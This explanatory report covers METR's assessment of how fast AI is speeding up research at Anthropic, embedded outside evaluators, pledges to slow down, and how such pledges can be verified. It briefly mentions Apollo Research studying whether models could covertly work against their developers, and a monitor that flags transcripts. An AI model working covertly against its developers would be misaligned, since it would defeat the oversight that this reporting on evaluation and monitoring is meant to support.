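Anthropic also publishes acceleration estimates in its models' system cards. thezvi reports two from the months after the August Risk Report: a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in the card for a model in the smaller Haiku line.

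| Where the estimate appears | Acceleration | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| August Risk Report, public version | Below 2 | Anthropic |
| August Risk Report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above | Anthropic |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | METR, from one Anthropic indicator |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 | Anthropic |
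| METR's November assessment, benchmark scores only | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The last three rows don't form a trend, even though the figures rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks. "At least 1.5" is a minimum, consistent with the estimate of almost 2 that Anthropic had already written down privately in August. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer unreleased models to the calculation. None of the estimates is independent of Anthropic, since METR's figures also rely on the company's records.

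Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is one of the two people who approve its Risk Reports. On the day METR published, he wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of how fast AI was progressing inside the company, including where it stood relative to its policy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reported this and said that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

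It is unclear whether Anthropic had published the analysis by early December. To be useful, the analysis would have to give the baseline rate Anthropic uses for its threshold, the current rate with a margin of error, and the company's estimate of how much of the difference is due to AI. Even if the analysis is late or vague, the policy still requires another Risk Report by about mid-February 2027, in which Anthropic must say whether it has crossed the threshold.

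## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study how much faster the company's models were improving than before, and how much of the increase came from AI. The Risk Reports had left both questions open. METR published its answers on 5 November, together with its review of the August Risk Report. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

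### Staff, data and terms

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly six months of one person's work. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and took the rest of its evidence from company records. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of those records, which included:

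- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and of model strength, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- the computing power Anthropic used for training in many areas;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, code volume and spending on agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

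Cunningham and colleagues had called the lack of public knowledge about the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories a major gap, and METR now had data on it. METR considered the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely to be the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also meant that METR relied on Anthropic to explain Anthropic's data.

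METR's access was limited. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but excluded the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR worked entirely from records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had run its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before reviewing the February Risk Report, but this time it had only Anthropic's scores for the newest models.

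METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for projects that include tracking RSI. It therefore doesn't rely on any one company's money, though it still needs companies to grant it access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, Bot Mutiny reports. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

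On 14 October METR published its approach to risk assessment, including transparency. It said METR could disclose whether any finding depended significantly on information that Anthropic had redacted. METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic could remove the evidence for a conclusion from the public report but could not change the conclusion.

### What AECI measures

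METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind borrow a method from school examinations, in which a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty sit on the same scale. In the basic version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and k that best match all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that took partly different tests.

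Suppose k is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points above that scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. Each further 10 points adds less to the score, so near the top of a test a small error in the score becomes a large error in the index. This matters for METR's result because Anthropic's models are getting close to the top of its benchmarks.

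### Fitting a change of slope

To find out whether progress has sped up, an analyst can plot each model's index score against its date and fit a line with one bend in it:

score = A + B × (years since the start) + E × (years since the bend)

A is the starting score, B is the earlier slope in points per year, and E is the extra slope after the bend. Before the bend, the last term is zero. The acceleration factor is (B + E) / B.

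Anthropic has reported that a line through eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rises about 13.6 points a year. If that was the earlier rate, an acceleration factor of 1.9 would mean about 26 points a year now.

METR's main analysis gave 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR calculated this figure from Anthropic's scores, so it was reviewed from outside but not independently measured. METR could date an unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models. If models were dated only by release, one that staff had used for three months beforehand would appear on the chart three months late.

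Slopes estimated from only a few models are unreliable. In Epoch AI's public table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and an updated version scored 134.3 four months later. That is about 13 points a year, but the uncertainty in the second score ran from 129.9 to 138.7, so the rate could have been anywhere from about zero to 26. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ran from 1.86 to 4.28 times, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The highest estimate would mean more than eight months of progress in two.

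One strong model also isn't enough to tell whether a higher rate will last. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only about 1 point above it. Suppose Anthropic usually gains 13.6 points a year and one unusually good model adds a one-time 5.8. The company then gains 19.4 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount, and goes back to 13.6 the year after. If the yearly rate has risen instead, the company keeps gaining at the faster rate.

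Only models that came after the jump can settle whether it was a one-time event or a lasting change, and METR had scores for three of them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Their scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. That finding is more important than the small increase they brought over Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7.

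### Why the range runs from 1.1 to 2.9

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for METR's choice of which models to include, which can matter a lot. In its own work on acceleration, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. One counts only models that beat every earlier model, and another counts the main numbered releases. The first would exclude Opus 4.7, because Mythos Preview had already beaten it, but the second would include it and so lower the recent slope.

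The result also depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. A model that goes from 88% to 95% on a benchmark has improved a great deal if the benchmark contains many very hard tasks, but much less if the last few tasks are only slightly harder than the rest. When METR changed this assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

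A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic now makes nearly three years' progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't establish that Anthropic's pace has doubled. METR's overall estimate of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also rests on other internal evidence, much of which the public can't see. METR's team disagreed, but most of the staff on the project came to believe that the pace had probably doubled.

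### Anthropic compared with everyone else

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, the other developers' scores would be a poor guide to real capability, and 1.4 would be weak evidence about Anthropic.

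METR's estimate depends as much on the earlier rate as on the current one. A pace of 26 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 13.7, but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 18.6. METR lists an unusually slow period for Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

If Anthropic had fallen behind, some of its acceleration could have come from catching up. For example, if the best models from all developers improve by 15 points a year, a company that gains only 10 points a year for two years falls 10 points behind. If it then gains 20 points a year for two years, it has doubled its own pace but only caught up. It could do this partly by adopting methods its competitors had already tested. METR's published figures can't rule this out, though the strength of the unreleased models makes catching up a less convincing explanation for the most recent months.

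METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, also falls almost entirely after progress sped up across the field. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Comparing today's pace with that of 2022 and 2023 would probably give a larger acceleration factor.

### Ruling out training compute

METR had Anthropic's figures on training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Such growth would be an obvious explanation other than AI.

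Training compute that triples every year adds a similar amount to capability each year, so it contributes to progress without accelerating it. It could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster, for example by quintupling every year.

Steady growth in compute also means that everything else must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose compute provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still contributes the same amount. If the total rate rises from 1 to 1.9 and compute supplies 0.5 throughout, the other sources, such as better algorithms and data, must rise from 0.5 to 1.4, a 2.8-fold increase. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's text, METR similarly writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that other inputs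 would probably have to grow remarkably.

METR's finding is about the chips that train models. A company could also speed up its research by giving its staff more chips for experiments, or by hiring more people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas.

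METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It guesses that AI's share is about 80%. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. The public report doesn't break this share down by stage of training, so readers can't tell whether AI helps at every stage or mainly at one.

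### How much of a doubling comes from AI

Suppose the 1.9 is exact, AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, and the causes simply add up. AI then contributes 0.72 and everything else 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate.

AI therefore makes Anthropic about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) as fast as the company would be today if nobody there used AI. Either this figure or the 1.9, which compares today with the past, could reasonably be called the speed-up from AI.

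The table gives the second kind of figure for different accelerations and different shares due to AI.

| Overall acceleration | If AI causes 60% of the extra | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would have to speed up by a factor of about 2.7 overall to be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

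Other assumptions change the answer. If the causes multiply instead of adding, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.9 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Anthropic also used some AI during the comparison period, and removing all AI help would remove that contribution too. If AI supplied a tenth of the progress in that period, progress without AI would now be 1.08 times the old rate, and AI would make Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast.

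Because of these differences, people could honestly disagree about whether Anthropic has reached "a factor of 2 attributable to AI". Under its safety policy, the test is a doubling of overall progress that is substantially attributable to automation. A share of 80% seems enough to count as substantial, so the disagreement would be about whether progress has really doubled and which earlier rate to compare it with. But if the comparison is with research without AI, as in Benzinga's account of the August Risk Report, METR's central figures give a factor of about 1.6, and someone could still truthfully write in October that AI had not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

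### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, which sounds far too large to fit with a doubling, but METR treated that figure as very weak evidence. It was the average from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and it was twice the average staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

Even so, the two figures could both be right if the 12-fold gain applied to only part of the company's work. Under the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold speedup on 55% of the work makes the whole about twice as fast. The other 45% might be waiting for training runs or deciding which results to trust. If the speedup on the same 55% had been only six-fold in the summer, the whole would have been about 1.8 times as fast. Staff could therefore feel twice as productive as in the summer, while the company's overall pace rose by less than 10%.

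The polls are more useful for showing the direction of change. Staff gave higher answers to the same kind of question about a newer model, which at least suggests they found it more helpful. The increase could also come from enthusiasm for a new tool, or from people copying reactions their colleagues had already posted.

### Bottlenecks and well-specified tasks

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, in computing power for training or experiments, or in data. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

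This is weaker than a finding that no bottleneck exists. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as more detailed information arrived, and it might well have changed again with more time. METR is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the details, so outside experts can't look for a limit that METR missed. Even if there were no bottleneck, AI's help might not be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether it is.

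Researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR reports that AI can't do this yet.

All of METR's estimates concern well-specified tasks, such as making a program pass a set of tests, where the goal is clear and someone can check the result. They don't cover tasks like deciding whether a new line of research deserves three months of work. If Anthropic's models improve mainly at well-specified tasks, AECI will overstate their general progress. But METR also found evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact, and signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

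### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, but it includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence METR saw but could not describe.

METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An economist or a researcher at a rival laboratory might have weighed the same evidence differently. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check METR's arithmetic or weigh the evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement, as METR conceded.

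Companies had removed much less from METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's September figures for safety's share therefore remain self-reported, although METR would have been well placed to check them.

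### McCandlish's defence

McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his own. He said the redactions protected commercially sensitive information and withheld "a roadmap" that others could use to go faster, which he thought would increase the risks that worry METR. He called the decision to redact a trade-off that Anthropic was still reviewing.

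The argument is strong for some of the missing evidence. If Anthropic had revealed that one stage of training was improving five times as fast as another, a competitor would know where to direct its computing power. Details of a bottleneck that Anthropic had overcome and others had not would help a competitor in the same way.

The case for redacting totals is weaker. A single company-wide figure for growth in algorithmic efficiency would reveal no technique, yet METR's estimates of algorithmic progress are among the redactions. Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a further commercial reason to be careful, and readers can't tell whether a given redaction guards against a faster AI race or protects Anthropic from its competitors.

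METR could not settle that for them, and it reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced a separate arrangement for six METR employees, whose terms did not apply to the acceleration assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement limits redactions to areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

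### How others responded

The most basic criticism predates METR's report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims is premature, because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Her METR colleagues had no agreed rules for measuring acceleration, so the hidden evidence is a bigger loss than it would be in a financial audit, where accountants have such rules.

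Brinsa thinks the main story is how little of the evidence outsiders see, and how late they see it. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators read the full report without revealing it to competitors.

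According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi himself was not surprised by the result and changed his expectations only slightly. It is somewhat reassuring that METR had not expected its conclusion, since people are usually more careful with evidence that contradicts their expectations.

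Some readers went much further than METR. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. The published index provides little support for such precise dates because it has only two readings, less than 1% in February and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. If the share had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100% before METR's report came out.

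### What outsiders gained

Anthropic had already published its own acceleration figures, and METR's 1.9 is only slightly higher than the latest. METR's more valuable additions are the stated comparison period, the estimate of AI's share, and the range of results under different analysis choices. The lower end of that range, 1.1, is particularly useful to sceptics, who could not have calculated it from a single company estimate. METR also found that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

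Outsiders still depend on Anthropic for data. If Anthropic's benchmark scores contain a systematic error, METR's estimate probably contains it too. The interviews could expose some mistakes, but only if staff knew about them. The estimate also covers only one company at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind is accelerating at a similar rate.

Part of the estimate should become easier to check. When Anthropic releases models as capable as Models 3 and 4, Epoch AI can score them on its own index and fit a new trend. If the steeper slope appears there too, it will support the 1.9 without the redacted evidence. The 80% will remain a guess, because benchmark scores don't show whether people or AI did the research.

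## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories and the pledges to slow down

METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration ended on 29 October 2026, so it can't show whether the company has sped up or slowed down since. Tracking those changes requires an assessor who remains at the company. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer permanently admit outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so even if no other company did.

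Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where laws hinder this. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, possibly including a "speed limit" on RSI. He expected companies to have more success setting voluntary standards with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

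### Who gets in, and on what terms

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei promised these evaluators desks, badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess the alignment of models during and after training. These tasks don't require measuring the pace of research, but Anthropic said later in September that it wanted embedded evaluators to monitor measures such as its Automation Index.

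The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. If Accenture earns more from the partnership than from the evaluation, a damning report could cost it more than the evaluation pays.

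METR, which accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, is a better test of the idea. Since October, six of its staff have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic has also given up the right to block METR's publications.

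Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. In October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, which implies that Accenture's access was more limited.

It is unclear who can dismiss an evaluator. Because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could presumably end it, and METR's main recourse would be to tell the public.

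Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. If each of the six read 100 transcripts each working day and did nothing else, they would read 3% of the total. If two of the 100,000 were serious, a random 3% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one.

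### OpenAI's pledge and its four pilots

On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", as Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
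- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that are only used internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what goes on inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

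None of these assignments covers how fast OpenAI's research is moving or how much of it AI does. thezvi welcomes the work but points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. The assessors also have no access to Slack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which staff they interview.

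Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI keep Apollo from reporting anything that staff know but nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

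Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

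### Other developers and the White House accord

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but didn't name any policy he would adopt. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make it harder for outsiders to judge the pace of progress, because companies' internal models would be further ahead of the ones outsiders can test.

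Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, under which companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and it left open how much access the auditor would get, who would pay and to whom the auditor would report. A company could arguably satisfy it with a one-week review by a firm of its own choosing. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had admitted an embedded evaluator by early December.

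The accord may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said their work supported its commitments under the accord. The announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, thezvi notes.

### Standing evaluators and one-off assessments

The table compares METR's standing team at Anthropic with a fixed-term pilot at OpenAI and with METR's completed assessment of Anthropic's acceleration.

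| | METR's standing team at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | METR's acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Anthropic pledged permanent access | Four months | Eleven weeks |
| Access | Tools roughly comparable to those of internal risk teams | Selected models, data, records and staff | Company records and interviews on agreed topics |
| Independence | METR takes no payment from Anthropic | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview | METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions |
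| Right to publish | Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories | OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Disagreement | METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions | METR could disclose that redactions mattered |

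The clearest advantage of a standing team for tracking pace is continuity. The team could repeat METR's acceleration estimate with the same method whenever Anthropic finished a model, and would soon have a series of estimates instead of one. It would also be present when something went wrong. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack arrived afterwards and initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

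A standing evaluator can also look for problems that nobody has asked about. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them, so that kind of review starts from what the company has chosen to claim.

An evaluator who stays at a company becomes more dependent on it. Someone who has friends there and needs the company to renew their access has more to lose from a harsh report than someone who leaves next week. Neither arrangement provides an arbiter if the evaluator and the company disagree. Bank examiners have a regulator's powers behind them, but METR can only publish its objection or leave, and leaving would end the visibility it was there to provide.

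### Why promises about pace need evidence

In their July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole field, and asked the US government to help create them. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The letter did not specify the tools. In response, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* speeding up work on verification technology that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements.

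Distrust can stop companies from slowing down even when they all want to. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 10, and racing ahead while its rival slows down at 8. If the rival breaks its promise, the company loses 20 by having slowed down and 10 by having raced. With p as the chance that the rival keeps its promise, slowing down is the better choice if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 8p − 10(1 − p)

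This holds only if p is above 0.83. A blog post from the rival is unlikely to make the company that confident, but a report from evaluators with access to the rival's records might. If the company valued racing ahead alone at 12 instead of 8, though, it would race even if it were certain its rival was honest. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes both situations.

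The same article draws a lesson from arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not detect. Amodei cites SALT, the Cold War agreement on missiles, as a model for limiting recursive self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

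There is also no agreed measure of how advanced the frontier is. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people. Developers could raise these limits in stages as safety methods improve. OpenAI wants to use perplexity as the measure and has promised to publish its results regularly. The proposal sets no numerical limit and names no body to enforce one.

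Anthropic promised that day to delay one training run by six weeks and to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capability research. Outsiders could not tell from public test scores whether a company had kept promises this small. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic gains very roughly 26 points a year on its capability index. At that rate, it gains about 3 points in six weeks and 1 point in 14 days, while the uncertainty in a single model's score can exceed 4 points in either direction.

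### The November delay

Amodei announced both commitments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

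To confirm the delay, an outsider would have to see the November date in a schedule that Anthropic wrote before it decided to wait. Documents from the decision would show whether the reason was security or something else, such as late chips. The outsider would also need records of large computing jobs up to the day pretraining starts, and a definition of what counts as starting. Without that definition, a company could call the early part of a large run an experiment.

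Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that "there is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit", because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough security work to proceed. Tech Trenches still believes that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic told investors in October about a delay, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

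The criticism is right that the public cannot check whether the run was delayed, but it is too strong as a claim about everyone. Six METR staff have been inside Anthropic since October with tools similar to those its risk teams use, so they might be able to find the old schedule and see when the run starts. It is unclear whether anyone has asked them to do this, or whether Anthropic has responded directly to the criticism. A sensible test will come in January, when METR could publicly confirm the start date or a further delay.

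Even a confirmed delay might slow progress by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects are continuing. In an example in Anthropic's safety policy, algorithmic efficiency triples in a normal year. At that rate, training would become about 14% more efficient in six weeks, or about 29% at twice the normal pace. A run that would have taken 90 days in November would then take 79 or 70 days in January, recovering 11 or 20 of the 42 days lost. These figures assume that research continues at full speed, which is unlikely while Anthropic is moving staff to safety work. Amodei acknowledges that the smaller projects will make up some of the delay, but by no means all.

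### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says the aim is to give researchers time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

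An outsider would need more detailed records for this than for the delay. The records would have to show when training finished, which staff and agents used the model over the next 14 days, and what each job was for. The outsider would also need to know which models Anthropic counted as advancing the frontier and whether staff had used unfinished versions for capability research before the 14 days began.

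The exemption is the hardest part to check. Suppose agents run 10,000 jobs with the new model during the wait, and Anthropic labels all of them as safety work. If an evaluator read a random 200 and found that 10 were capability research, they could estimate that about 500 jobs broke the rule. But a job that builds better practice tasks for training might make the next model both safer and more capable, and two honest evaluators could label it differently. Evaluators would need written definitions, and Anthropic would have to keep the logs.

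Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei answered that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. He did not say that anyone would check the 14 days, record which jobs used the model or publish the log. An embedded evaluator could do such a check, but only with access close to an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered that access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

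Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants Congress to require embedded evaluators and a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before developers use a significantly more powerful model to improve its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a government agency could extend the wait and that exceptions for safety work would be narrow.

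A 90-day wait would affect research far more than a 14-day wait does. Anthropic finished training its unreleased Model 2 in July and Model 4 in September and October. Under a 90-day rule, its researchers could not have used Model 2 for capability work until October, when Model 4 was finished or nearly finished. They would always have been working with tools well behind the company's best model. That would give a company much more reason to label capability research as safety work, and an evaluator would have much more to check.

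## Reporting required by law and by securities rules

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would need an act of Congress. The laws that already cover frontier developers require much less, and they mostly address risk, not the speed of AI progress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers explain how they manage the dangers of models they use internally, but IFP points out that neither requires disclosure specific to automated research. A company can obey both without telling anyone how much of its research AI does or whether its rate of progress has doubled.

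### State laws on internal use

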